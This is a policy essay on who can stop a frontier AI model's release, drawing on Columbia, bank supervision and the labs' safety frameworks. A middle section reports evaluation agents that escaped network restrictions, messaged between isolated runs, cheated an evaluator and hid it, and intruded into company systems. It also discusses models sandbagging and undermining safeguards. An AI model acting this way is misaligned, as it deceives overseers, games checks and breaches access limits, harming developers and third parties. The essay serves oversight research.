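On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank about 82 seconds after launch and struck the left wing. NASA engineers saw the impact on film the next day. They couldn't tell how bad the damage was, so they asked for military images of the shuttle in orbit.

The chair of the mission's management team asked senior colleagues whether anyone had a formal requirement for images. None did, and the chair cancelled the request without consulting the engineers who were assessing the damage. Those engineers then learned that they had to show the images were mandatory, which was hard to do without seeing the wing. One of them wrote an email calling the refusal wrong, but did not send it to the managers.

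The engineers had to estimate the damage with a computer tool calibrated on debris hundreds of times smaller. They presented their results with the uncertainties, but the summary that reached the management team was that the foam posed no danger to the flight. Columbia broke up on re-entry on February 1, killing all seven astronauts. Investigators later concluded that a rescue by another shuttle might have been possible, though risky, if NASA had understood the damage early enough.

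The chair was also due to help manage the next launch, which might have been delayed if foam turned out to be a serious hazard. NASA safety staff attended the meetings but said little. After the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, an earlier commission had criticised NASA's "silent safety" system. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had expected to find a vigorous safety organisation instead, but it found that budget cuts and weak authority had again left safety staff dependent on the programme they were supposed to check.

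In 2003, NASA engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, although the agency's usual rule required proof that it was safe. The same reversal could happen at a deployment gate with any number of reviewers. If a biosecurity team must prove that a model is dangerous to get time for another test, a report that finds no danger may mean only that the team ran out of time.

### An engineering authority outside the programme

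The board recommended an independent technical authority, a group of engineers outside the shuttle programme with control over its technical standards. According to an excerpt published by Spaceflight Now, the authority alone could grant a waiver, which is permission to fly without meeting a standard. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it. Board member Stephen Turcotte explained to Warwick, writing for Flight International, that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins."

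Control over what counted as an anomaly was central to the accident. Foam had come off the same part of the tank three months earlier, but managers did not classify that loss as an in-flight anomaly, a label that would have required them to resolve the problem before flying again.

NASA set up the authority under its chief engineer and gave named specialists the right to rule on technical requirements. An outside task group found that NASA had met 12 of the board's 15 conditions for flying again, according to btw.media. The other three concerned debris from the tank, strengthening the shuttle and repairing it in orbit. NASA stopped flights again after Discovery flew in July 2005 and shed another large piece of foam.

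The next launch tested the new authority's power. In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both declared Discovery "no-go" because more foam might come off. NASA's administrator overrode them, reasoning that the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The two officials recorded their objections but did not appeal, and Discovery flew safely that July.

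NASA's process was therefore more like a very senior advisory review than a veto. It was still a large change from 2003, when the engineers' concern did not reach anyone who had to answer it. In 2006, the administrator heard the objection directly from the people who raised it, gave a reason for rejecting it and had a fallback for the crew. One safe flight does not show that he judged the risk correctly.

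### One "no-go" holds the count

NASA used something like a veto in the countdown itself. Before a launch, the official running the countdown polls each station in turn, and each answers "go" or "no-go". One "no-go" holds the count until the team fixes the problem or the launch window closes, and the person who objects does not have to win an argument first. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on control of advanced AI, uses the poll to distinguish the power to stop from the power to recommend stopping.

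The poll works partly because engineers have written most of the criteria in advance. If a temperature or wind speed is outside its limit, the engineer at that station can say so without accusing anyone of bad judgement. A hold may also last only minutes, or a day if the launch window closes, so NASA can tolerate many mistaken holds to avoid one mistaken launch. A deployment gate could copy the poll most easily for tests with a fixed threshold. A biologist who finds a worrying answer that no threshold covers would still have to explain why it is worrying.

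A poll also collects objections only from the people it includes. In January 1986, engineers at the company that made Challenger's booster rockets argued against launching in cold weather, but their managers overruled them the night before the launch. The officials who made the final decision did not know about the engineers' objection, and the next morning's poll did not include them. Columbia also passed its poll, but foam struck it after launch, when NASA had no equivalent procedure that let one engineer insist on getting images.

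### Two systems of bank supervision that failed in 2008

In the financial crisis of 2008, large banks failed or needed rescue both in Britain, which had largely merged its financial regulators, and in the United States, which had not. This is a useful check on the first two cases, which make independent specialists look like the obvious remedy.

Britain's Financial Services Authority supervised banks, insurers and investment firms, and policed how they treated customers. A parliamentary committee that investigated the collapse of the mortgage bank Northern Rock criticised the authority's poor supervision and the lack of clear leadership between it, the Bank of England and the Treasury. The authority's own Turner Review of 2009 found that its supervisors had concentrated on individual firms, and on their procedures more than their business risks. The Bank of England had concentrated on monetary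 policy. Although Britain had a "single regulator", neither institution had taken charge of risks to the financial system as a whole. A later report on the Royal Bank of Scotland found that the authority had assigned too few supervisors to the bank and paid too little attention to its capital compared with its treatment of customers.

In the United States, several federal agencies supervised banks, others supervised investment firms, and state officials supervised insurers. The 2011 majority report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that regulators had ample powers in many areas and chose not to use them. It also objected that firms could pick their regulator, which encouraged them to seek out the weakest one. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw savings banks and the parent company of the insurer AIG, relied on fees from the firms it supervised, so it would lose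 money if a large one left.

In the United States, a bank that disliked one supervisor could sometimes move to another, so having several regulators was very different from having several vetoes. The system resembled Sah and Stiglitz's polyarchy, in which one approval is enough.

The crisis also prompted arguments both for and against combining bank supervision with central banking. American critics wanted to take supervision away from the Federal Reserve because large banks had failed under its supervision. Its defenders replied that contact with banks gave the central bank information it needed for emergency lending and interest-rate decisions, as Carrigan describes. Congress left the Federal Reserve with its supervisory role, while Britain moved supervision into its central bank.

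In April 2013, Britain abolished the Financial Services Authority. The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, took over supervising the safety of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority took over supervising the treatment of customers. A Bank of England committee became responsible for risks to the whole system. A new bank makes one application, but either authority can refuse it, because the Prudential Regulation Authority can give permission only with the Financial Conduct Authority's consent.

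Other countries' experience gives no clear verdict on that design:

| Country | Supervision in 2008 | Large banks |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | One regulator for safety and customers | Several needed rescue |
| United States | Several regulators, with some choice between them | Several failed or needed rescue |
| Singapore | One regulator, which was also the central bank | None failed |
| Australia | Separate regulators for safety and customers | None failed |
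| Netherlands | Separate regulators for safety and customers | Several needed rescue |

These countries also differed in mortgage lending, capital levels and exposure to American assets, so the table can't show that regulatory structure made no difference. It does rule out the simple rule that merged regulators fail and divided ones succeed.

### Why a headcount of reviewers explains so little

In these cases, another colleague with the same job would usually not have supplied what the people whose warnings mattered lacked. A second Columbia damage team would have needed the same images and been refused them too. More MMS inspectors could not have enforced a rule that did not exist. Extra reviewers also provide less protection if they miss the same problems, as the redundancy models predict.

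Conflicting aims recur in the evidence in different forms. The law gave MMS two missions, Columbia's managers had a launch schedule to meet, and the thrift regulator's budget depended on its largest customers. None of these conflicts required merging specialist reviews. A lab could keep four separate teams and still recreate the problem by having the head of product set their budgets and bonuses. It could also merge all four and avoid much of the problem by having the merged team report to the board.

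The low standing of specialists is a separate problem, because a reviewer with no stake in the launch can still be too junior or too poorly informed to stop it. The offshore commission's proposals for higher technical pay and a fixed term address this more directly than reorganisation does. Giving specialists the right to order evidence would also help. Columbia's engineers needed a photograph before a veto could have been useful to them, and a specialist at an AI lab may similarly need another week of testing, or access to the model without its safeguards.

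Unclear responsibility can hurt both separate and merged systems. Nobody in Britain was responsible for the risk that many banks would run short of money at the same time. At a deployment gate, a single approver would be responsible for risks that cross fields, at least formally, but would still need someone to look for them. The shuttle programme lost Columbia despite having a clear chain of command.

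### The cases that inquiries never see

All of these lessons come from failures, which makes it easy to blame whatever the failures have in common. Suppose 80 regulators are merged and 20 are divided, and each has a 5% chance of a disaster over ten years. On average, four merged regulators and one divided regulator will have a disaster. An investigator who reads only those five inquiries might conclude that merging is dangerous, even though the risk was the same for both kinds. To compare the disaster rates, the investigator would also have to study the 95 regulators that had no disaster.

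The same problem arises within a single organisation. MMS kept roughly the same structure for 28 years. Offshore operations spilled about 121,000 barrels between 1975 and 2009, and Macondo spilled about 40 times that. Foam had come off the tank on more than 80% of the shuttle missions for which NASA had usable pictures, and nearly all of those shuttles returned safely. MMS's structure and the foam loss were also present in years without a disaster, so neither can fully explain why the disaster happened when it did.

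Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. In the earlier worked example, most of the biosecurity specialist's objections were mistaken. After a disaster, an inquiry would find the correct warning that the approver overrode. It would have no reason to look for the mistaken ones, even though they might explain why the approver had stopped listening.

Inquiries have practical limits too. The offshore commission had about six months and no power to compel testimony, and it could not yet reach the sunken rig. Four of the ten members of the American financial commission dissented from its report. The Columbia board warned that investigations too often blame "the last step in a complex process" (*Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report Excerpts*). Blaming the structure of oversight carries a similar risk, because a government can announce a reorganisation within a month but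 needs years to train enough engineers.

Records of near misses would help correct for this, since they include dangerous decisions that happened to end well. American law had never required offshore companies to report near misses. The United States had the highest reported death rate in offshore drilling among its peers but the lowest reported injury rate, which the National Commission took as a sign that companies were failing to report injuries. An AI developer could record every specialist objection, including those it later judged mistaken, and check what happened to the models it released despite objections. Rosenbacke and colleagues also propose that developers publish how many decisions changed after a challenge, which can be counted even in years without an accident.

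## Who can stop a release under the frontier labs' written rules

Under the leading AI developers' published rules, an executive or a small group of executives decides whether to release a model. No biosecurity, cyber, privacy or alignment team has a stated power to stop a release, and most of the developers' specialists are only advisers. NASA's rules gave the same role to two senior officials who objected to launching Discovery in 2006, so the agency's administrator was able to launch it anyway.

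The table compares six developers. OpenAI's row is based on the company's own rules as of late 2026. The other rows cover frameworks from 2025 and rely mostly on *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). Those frameworks may have been revised since. A company's board can normally overrule its executives even if the safety framework does not mention this power.

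| Developer | Main risks covered | Who assesses | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule | Specialist veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, AI self-improvement | Safety staff, sometimes with outside experts | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Board, whose Safety and Security Committee can halt a release | None |
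| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research | Internal teams, some outside evaluators | No standing committee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board | Possibly the officer |
| Google DeepMind | Weapons, cyberattack, manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment | Internal teams | Unclear | An internal governance body | Parent company and its board | None stated |
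| Meta | Cyberattack, chemical and biological weapons | Staff from several disciplines | Unclear | A leadership team | Board | None stated |
| Microsoft | Weapons, cyberattack, advanced autonomy | Internal teams | Unclear | Designated senior executives | Board | None stated |
| xAI | Weapons, cyberattack, loss of control | Internal risk owners | Unclear | Unclear | Board | None stated |

OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft therefore already have something close to a single approver with advisory reviews, at least for the catastrophic risks in their frameworks. Meta reviews its products through a separate process. Anthropic may be an exception, and the rules at Google DeepMind and xAI are too vague to classify with confidence. For most of these companies, merging the power to decide would change little in the written rules. How easily the approver can reject the specialists' advice, and who learns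 of the rejection, matter more.

### How a recommendation moves through OpenAI

OpenAI's chain, set out in its 2025 Preparedness Framework, is the most explicit of the six. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The company still used it in September to rate Astra "Critical" for cyber capability (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*). OpenAI's newsroom page, *Safety*, listed no replacement between October 7 and November 9.

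OpenAI sets out these steps:

1. Staff run automated tests on every model the framework covers and put the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reads the report. It can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a danger threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as expert attempts to misuse the model or a laboratory study.
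3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protections against each, how well those protections work and how much risk remains.
4. The group recommends release, asks for more evidence or recommends changes.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can accept the remaining risk.
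6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

Step 1 requires people to run the tests. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputes this (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

The advisers depend heavily on OpenAI's leadership, which appoints the group's members and chair. Members serve one-year terms, so a chief executive tired of objections could replace an adviser with someone more agreeable at the end of the year instead of overriding the group. The group also cannot "filibuster", so leadership may decide without waiting for its advice.

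OpenAI's advisory group also merges some of its members' views before its advice reaches leadership. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so the group could recommend a release despite a biosecurity expert's objection. If leadership followed that recommendation, a count of the times it overrode the group would miss the disagreement. OpenAI promises to document the group's decision and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, within limits for sensitive material. The framework does not expressly require a separate record of each member's dissent.

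The group has firmer authority over what counts as a danger. It approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm, and decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. The Columbia case showed that control over definitions matters. But the group can only recommend changes to the framework itself, and leadership has the final say on those changes as well as on the release.

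Some of OpenAI's rules constrain its leaders, if they follow them. A model with "High" capability needs sufficient safeguards before release. A "Critical" model also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be sufficient. The chief executive still judges whether the safeguards are sufficient.

OpenAI can also relax its requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and conclude that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must then announce the change and keep its own safeguards stricter than the competitor's. A specialist who correctly judged a model dangerous could therefore be overruled because another company had already released a similar one.

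### A board committee with the power to halt

The Safety and Security Committee has the clearest veto in OpenAI's structure. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that monitors the company's restructuring, says the committee's authority over safety measures extends "up to and including halting model releases". It belongs to the nonprofit that oversees the business, and the chief executive cannot overrule the committee.

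The committee is made up of directors, so it depends on others to tell it what the tests found. The framework gives it "visibility into processes" and the right to demand reports from leadership, but does not require its approval for every release. A model can therefore be released because a warning never reached the committee, whereas a missing report would hold up the launch if the committee had to sign off.

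In practice, the committee seems to look at models before release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, has testified that it formally requested two delays and at other times asked for more data before its final review.

A committee of this kind suits disputes that are serious and rare. It could not easily settle every disagreement about a filter, and a junior biologist may hesitate to take a complaint to the board. It would help if each specialist team could take objections directly to the committee, particularly after the Safety Advisory Group had rejected them. OpenAI lets any employee raise concerns about possible violations of the framework, but a specialist can disagree with a risk judgement even when no one has broken a rule.

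### What OpenAI added in 2026

On May 28, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets California's AI transparency law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) described its older Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. The new framework has a lower threshold for severe harm, which includes any risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

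It also covers harmful manipulation, although OpenAI does not yet estimate that risk before release the way it estimates weapons, cyber and loss-of-control risks. It argues that monitoring after release may work better against, for example, a covert campaign to influence an election. Even a manipulation specialist with a veto would therefore have little to present at a deployment gate.

The governance framework refers to the Preparedness Framework for the chain of decision-makers on a release. It adds a second overseer in Europe, where OpenAI's Irish subsidiary is legally the provider of the models. OpenAI gives that subsidiary's board "systemic risk oversight" for EU purposes, but does not say whether the board could block a European launch by itself.

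The bigger change is legal. OpenAI must write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that judgement. Stelling and colleagues note that California's law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, although it is still unclear what would count as a violation. An approver may be allowed to reject a recommendation, but releasing a model after finding its risks unacceptable would break a published commitment. The law therefore gives companies a reason to keep their commitments, but also to word them vaguely.

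In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a review before each move between three stages of a model's life: research, use by staff and release to the public. During research, OpenAI keeps the model in a sandbox, a closed test environment. Before and during staff use, it tests alignment and monitors behaviour closely. For public release, it adds protection against misuse by large numbers of people.

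OpenAI had already argued for checks during training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it does not yet expect to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

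Earlier gates matter because staff can give a powerful model access to company systems months before its public release. Ziosi and colleagues note that outsiders know much less about how labs approve internal use than about how they approve releases, and that some researchers suspect the internal rules are largely absent. A specialist who could veto only the public release could not block this earlier internal use. Each extra review gives specialists another chance to object, but whether they can block a deployment depends on whose sign-off is required.

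### Anthropic's officer, chief executive and trust

Anthropic's 2025 rules give responsibility to two people, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, while OpenAI's name one. The officer's duties include "approving relevant model training or deployment decisions" and making sure the safety policy has enough resources. Anthropic promised to seek feedback on the pair's conclusions but had no standing committee to advise them.

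Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer makes decisions or advises and challenges the people who do, a point the rules could settle in one sentence. If the officer and the chief executive must both sign, the officer can block a release the chief executive wants, but if the chief executive prevails when they disagree, the officer is a senior adviser.

An officer with a real veto would still be one person covering every field, and would have to understand a virologist's warning well enough to act on it, just as a single approver would. The veto would protect against a chief executive who ignored a warning that both of them understood, but it would do little if neither understood the warning. Both may also miss the same problem if they rely on the same summary.

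Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust receive summaries of the test results. Fortune reports that the trust elects a majority of the board and that its trustees may not directly hold company stock (*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...*, October 2026). This gives people with no direct financial stake in a launch a say in who supervises the chief executive. Replacing directors could change how Anthropic handles future models, but it would be a slow and clumsy way to delay an imminent release.

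Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90% for its advisory committee and Anthropic 10%. They gave Anthropic 75% for having an executive risk officer and OpenAI zero. A company could have both, with a committee that collects the specialists' views and an officer who must agree before the chief executive can proceed with a release.

### Where privacy sits

Privacy is mostly absent from these frameworks because of how they define severe harm. A leak of a million users' conversations could ruin lives, but it would be unlikely to kill thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI also tracks only harms that are immediate or impossible to remedy, that people could not already cause with older tools, and that it can measure by testing a model's capabilities. Privacy harms often come from how a company stores data, which a capability test would not reveal.

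The governance framework covers privacy under security, as part of a programme to protect model weights, training data and customer data. It lists who may propose changes to the framework, including the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer and the general counsel. The list does not include a privacy officer, though a lawyer or compliance chief could raise the same concerns.

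EU law gives internal privacy reviewers unusual protection. Under Articles 37 to 39 of the GDPR, an organisation must appoint a data protection officer if its core work involves monitoring people or handling sensitive data on a large scale. The officer reports to the highest level of management. The employer must involve the officer early in every data protection question, and may not tell them how to do the job or dismiss or penalise them for doing it. When a company assesses a high-risk use of personal data, it must ask for the officer's advice.

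The data protection officer still has no veto, because the company makes the decision and is responsible for the result. A veto would also fit poorly with the law, which bars the officer from having other duties that create a conflict of interest. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that such a conflict may exist if those duties include deciding why and how the company processes personal data. An officer who could approve or refuse each use of data might be checking their own decisions.

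The officer is the regulator's contact inside the company, and the officer's advice carries weight partly because the regulator may read it later. If an assessment finds a high risk that the company cannot reduce, Article 36 requires the company to consult the regulator before processing begins. Article 58 lets the regulator ban the processing, so an approver who ignores the officer risks being overruled by the regulator.

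The data protection officer has stronger job protection than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and a more powerful outside authority to turn to. A lab could immediately give its biosecurity lead the same protection against dismissal and instruction, but it could not create the regulator. Without one, the biosecurity lead's advice would still be easier to ignore than the data protection officer's.

### The labs' case for a common process

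OpenAI considers risks together mainly because a model that escaped its sandbox or monitoring could undermine the company's control of every other risk. In its framework, OpenAI is concerned about the combination of strong hacking skills and the ability to work for long periods without human direction.

Some invented figures show how a finding in one field can make a test result in another less reassuring. Suppose 5% of models are dangerous in biology, and the biosecurity tests catch 90% of those and wrongly flag 5% of the rest. A model that passes has about a 0.55% chance of being dangerous. Then the alignment team finds a 30% chance that a dangerous model would hide its ability and pass anyway. On that estimate, the tests catch only 63% of dangerous models, and the chance that a model which passes is dangerous rises to about 2%, even though its biosecurity result hasn't changed.

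According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, between May and July 2026 agents in OpenAI's training and cyber evaluations bypassed network restrictions, passed messages between runs that were supposed to stay separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide the cheating. The agents also broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July.

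Constantin reports that OpenAI underestimated what the escaped model could do, and so left out monitoring, a safeguard against loss of control. OpenAI now requires monitoring that samples every token, the small unit of text a model processes, during reinforcement learning on its most capable models. This monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes and adds about 20% to the computing cost. A cyber team assessing the escape, an alignment team studying the cheating and an infrastructure team paying for the monitoring would each have seen only part of the problem.

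The Preparedness Framework handles some interactions with rules that link one review to another. If a model reaches the High or Critical level in any tracked field, OpenAI also requires a report on safeguards against misalignment. If a model can deliberately underperform and tends to do so, evaluators must work around this or assume a cautious upper limit on its ability. If it tends to undermine safeguards, the safety argument must hold despite that behaviour.

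Under such rules, an alignment finding can trigger a new biosecurity test, and the biologist still keeps a veto. Interactions between risks would justify merging the decisions only if someone had to accept more of one risk to reduce another.

Reducing one risk can increase another. For example, storing users' conversations can help a misuse team but harm privacy. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' frameworks mostly judge each risk by itself and do not explain how to combine them. It is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should be enough to block a model.

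Some other industries have an established practice of accepting a higher risk in one place if another risk falls by at least as much. This can work when the harms are comparable, such as two ways a machine could injure its operator. It works badly for harms as different as a pathogen and a data leak, and it would let an approver offset a biosecurity warning with progress on privacy, much like the averaging rule in the earlier worked example. A company could avoid this by first setting a maximum for each risk and allowing trade-offs only below those limits.

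### How outsiders score the rules

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a risk-management organisation, scored 12 developers' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

The gap was widest for governance, which covers who decides, who advises and who checks:

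| Developer | Governance score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% |
| OpenAI | 35% |
| Microsoft | 25% |
| xAI | 16% |
| Meta | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% |
| Median of all 12 | 20% |
| Best practice on every criterion | 75% |

Developers were better at describing how they decide than at describing who can challenge the decision. Ten of the 12 scored at least 50% for their procedures for approving or refusing a model. Seven scored 10% or less on challenge functions, meaning people whose job includes pushing back on management. Seven also scored zero for internal audit. This fits the hypothesis that developers usually already have an approver, and that the advice the approver receives is the weak part.

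Most frameworks also weaken their rules by attaching phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to major steps like pausing development. xAI writes that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". Meta made a clearer promise to stop development if its mitigations failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If another tool offered similar help, a reviewer at Meta could show that a model was dangerous and still fail to trigger the rule.

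SaferAI's own researchers helped propose the framework used for the scores, and another group might weight its 65 criteria differently. The study measures whether a commitment exists on paper, so a company with good habits and a short document would score badly. It also could not show whether companies with high scores made better release decisions. The written rules still matter, because a specialist in a dispute with the chief executive may have little else to rely on.

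METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* gives a more favourable picture because it lists the features the policies share without grading them. These include accountability and conditions for halting development. The two accounts are compatible, since a policy can commit a lab to oversight without specifying who has the power to act on it.

### A test for the power to say no

Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the ability to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop or limit the action in time, with consequences for failing to use that ability when necessary. Under this definition, most of these arrangements do not count as control, because a power to warn, audit or publish is not enough.

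They ask developers to answer three questions in public. Who inside the company can block a release, and who is accountable for approving one? Who outside the company checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it? An adequate answer must include a named person, a date, a number that someone else could measure, and a stopping procedure that someone has used or tested.

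OpenAI's published rules pass part of this test. They are dated and identify the chief executive as the decision-maker, but they also allow an unnamed delegate. They do not report how many recommendations leadership rejected or how long the checks took. The committee's two formal requests for delay are some evidence that it can stop a release, though a request that management accepts does not show what would happen if management resisted.

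The paper also warns against confusing rules for models with rules for people. Microsoft's draft code of conduct and Anthropic's published principles both require that the companies' models never resist being shut down. These rules apply once someone decides to shut a model down, but they don't specify who makes that decision.

The paper's first proposal is to record every consequential decision before anyone acts on it. The record would show who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it and whether anyone could still reverse it. The public would see a summary naming the decision-maker. Only an outside supervisor would see the challengers' names, so junior staff could object without risking their careers. Their pay and promotion should not depend on the decision going ahead either. After a serious failure, reviewers would ask whether the decision was reasonable given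 the evidence at the time. Otherwise, approvers might protect themselves by refusing every difficult case, as a surgeon can keep a low death rate by turning away the sickest patients.

Publishing the record would not stop a release, and the paper presents it as a first step before contracts and laws. Its evidence that small steps can lead to larger ones is a list of 50 older mechanisms, from referees to arms inspections, almost all of which began as one rule that one party adopted. Because the list consists of mechanisms that became established, it may leave out single rules that never led to anything.

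### What embedded assessors can see, publish and stop

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI committed their companies to giving outside evaluators close to the same access as employees. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff this access, and compared them to bank examiners who work inside the bank. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

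OpenAI followed in November with four assessors: METR and Apollo Research, which test models for dangerous behaviour, and Transluce and Goodfire, which study how models work internally. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessors evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring within an agreed scope, work in a secure on-site environment and can talk to employees. The rules also cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and how to resolve disputes. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

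This is a considerable improvement on the 2025 frameworks. None of the 12 that Stelling and colleagues scored contained a promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. A merged internal team would also be less likely to lose a warning if an outsider had read the same logs and could publish an account of them.

Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that at most labs, an outsider with access to a model can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop it. A bank examiner, by contrast, works for an authority that can restrict the bank. The researchers point out that banking supervision also began as an agreement among the banks and became binding only later, through legislation.

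METR's first major finding under the new conditions shows how much an outside review can add without a veto. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. METR gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

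The reason a model is safe matters for the next release. If its safeguards work, they may also keep a more capable successor safe, but an argument that the model lacks certain abilities no longer holds once a new model acquires them. METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. An approver who received only the agreed conclusion of "low risk" would not learn any of this.

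METR also saw examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic remains free to decide how to respond to that judgement.

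## Meta's move from privacy review to a single risk review

Meta is the closest documented case of a company absorbing a specialist review into a wider one. For years, it checked new features on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp for privacy risks before releasing them. In March 2026, it announced that it was turning this Privacy Review into a company-wide Risk Review that also covers safety, security and legal duties. Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, describes a process with AI at its core in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* and puts the volume at tens of thousands of reviews a year. Meta's most advanced AI models have separate rules.

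The results would be hard to interpret even if Meta published them, because within little more than a year the company also automated most reviews, gave product teams more control over launches and cut risk staff.

### The review that the FTC required

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, accused Facebook (now Meta) of violating a 2012 privacy order. Facebook paid a $5 billion penalty and accepted stricter terms. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) requires the company to review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before launch and to record the outcome, such as approval, approval with conditions or rejection.

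If a product poses a material risk, for instance because it is aimed at children or uses health data, the company must write a Privacy Review Statement. The statement must list any known safeguards the company rejected and explain why it rejected each one. An investigator could later use it to see which protections the company had decided against.

The order does not give privacy reviewers a veto. The law firm Kelley Drye concluded that Facebook could still make changes with serious privacy implications, but would have to slow down and deliberate first.

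The order relies instead on showing the results to several people outside the product team. Every quarter, a compliance officer must send all the statements and a list of every review decision to the chief executive and to an outside assessor. Meta picks the assessor, subject to the FTC's approval. The assessor evaluates the whole privacy programme every two years and may not rely mainly on management's word. A committee of independent directors meets the assessor each quarter, without managers present for part of the meeting.

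Mark Zuckerberg and the compliance officers must each certify every quarter that the privacy programme complies with the order, and every year that the company as a whole does. They can personally face civil and criminal penalties for a false certification, according to the FTC (2019). Only the directors' committee can remove a compliance officer, so Zuckerberg cannot dismiss one for delaying a launch. The order does not give this protection to the reviewers who work for those officers.

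### From a meeting to a questionnaire

Privacy specialists did not do the old review alone. Meta's job advertisement *Privacy Program Manager, AI Product* describes a manager who brings together lawyers, policy staff, security engineers and others and leads them towards "consensus-based" solutions. The review could also delay a launch. Facebook's *Sharing Progress on Our Privacy Work* (2020) describes how it delayed a grant programme for small European businesses until it had validated safeguards for the data the company would receive.

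Meta was already reviewing an average of 1,200 products and features a month, or 14,400 a year, according to its *Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy* (2023). Swipe Insight's *Meta Reports $8 Billion Investment in Privacy Infrastructure Since 2019* puts the average at 1,400 a month by January 2025. Protti's "tens of thousands" includes other risk and compliance reviews, so it does not show how much the number of launches has grown since.

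Privacy teams started to lose influence before Meta announced the wider programme. In early 2025, a company memo gave them less authority to delay launches. Meta also planned to revisit past decisions because some practices had become "risk-averse", according to The Fly's summary of a report by The Information.

*Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), an investigation for the US broadcaster NPR based on internal documents, reported that Meta next planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. A product team would complete a questionnaire and usually receive an "instant decision" from an AI system, which would list the risks and what the team had to do about them. The team would then confirm for itself that it had met those requirements.

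| Step | Old review | 2025 plan | 2026 programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the product | Staff complete standard forms, sometimes for hours | Product team answers a questionnaire | AI fills in much of the paperwork |
| Find the risks | Privacy manager and colleagues from other fields | AI system | AI first, with experts double-checking |
| Set conditions | The same group, by consensus | AI system | AI suggests fixes for experts to review |
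| Clear the launch | Risk assessors | Product team, by confirming that it met the conditions | Not specified |
| Send a case to an expert | Human review is the default | Product team, if the risks are new or it wants advice | Experts concentrate on new and high-impact cases, but Meta does not specify who selects them |

The 2025 plan merged much of the intake and analysis but handed most launch decisions to the many product teams whose work the old reviewers had checked, so it did not create a single approver. A company could merge its reviews without giving product teams these decisions, for example by letting the AI system write the report and leaving the approval to a specialist.

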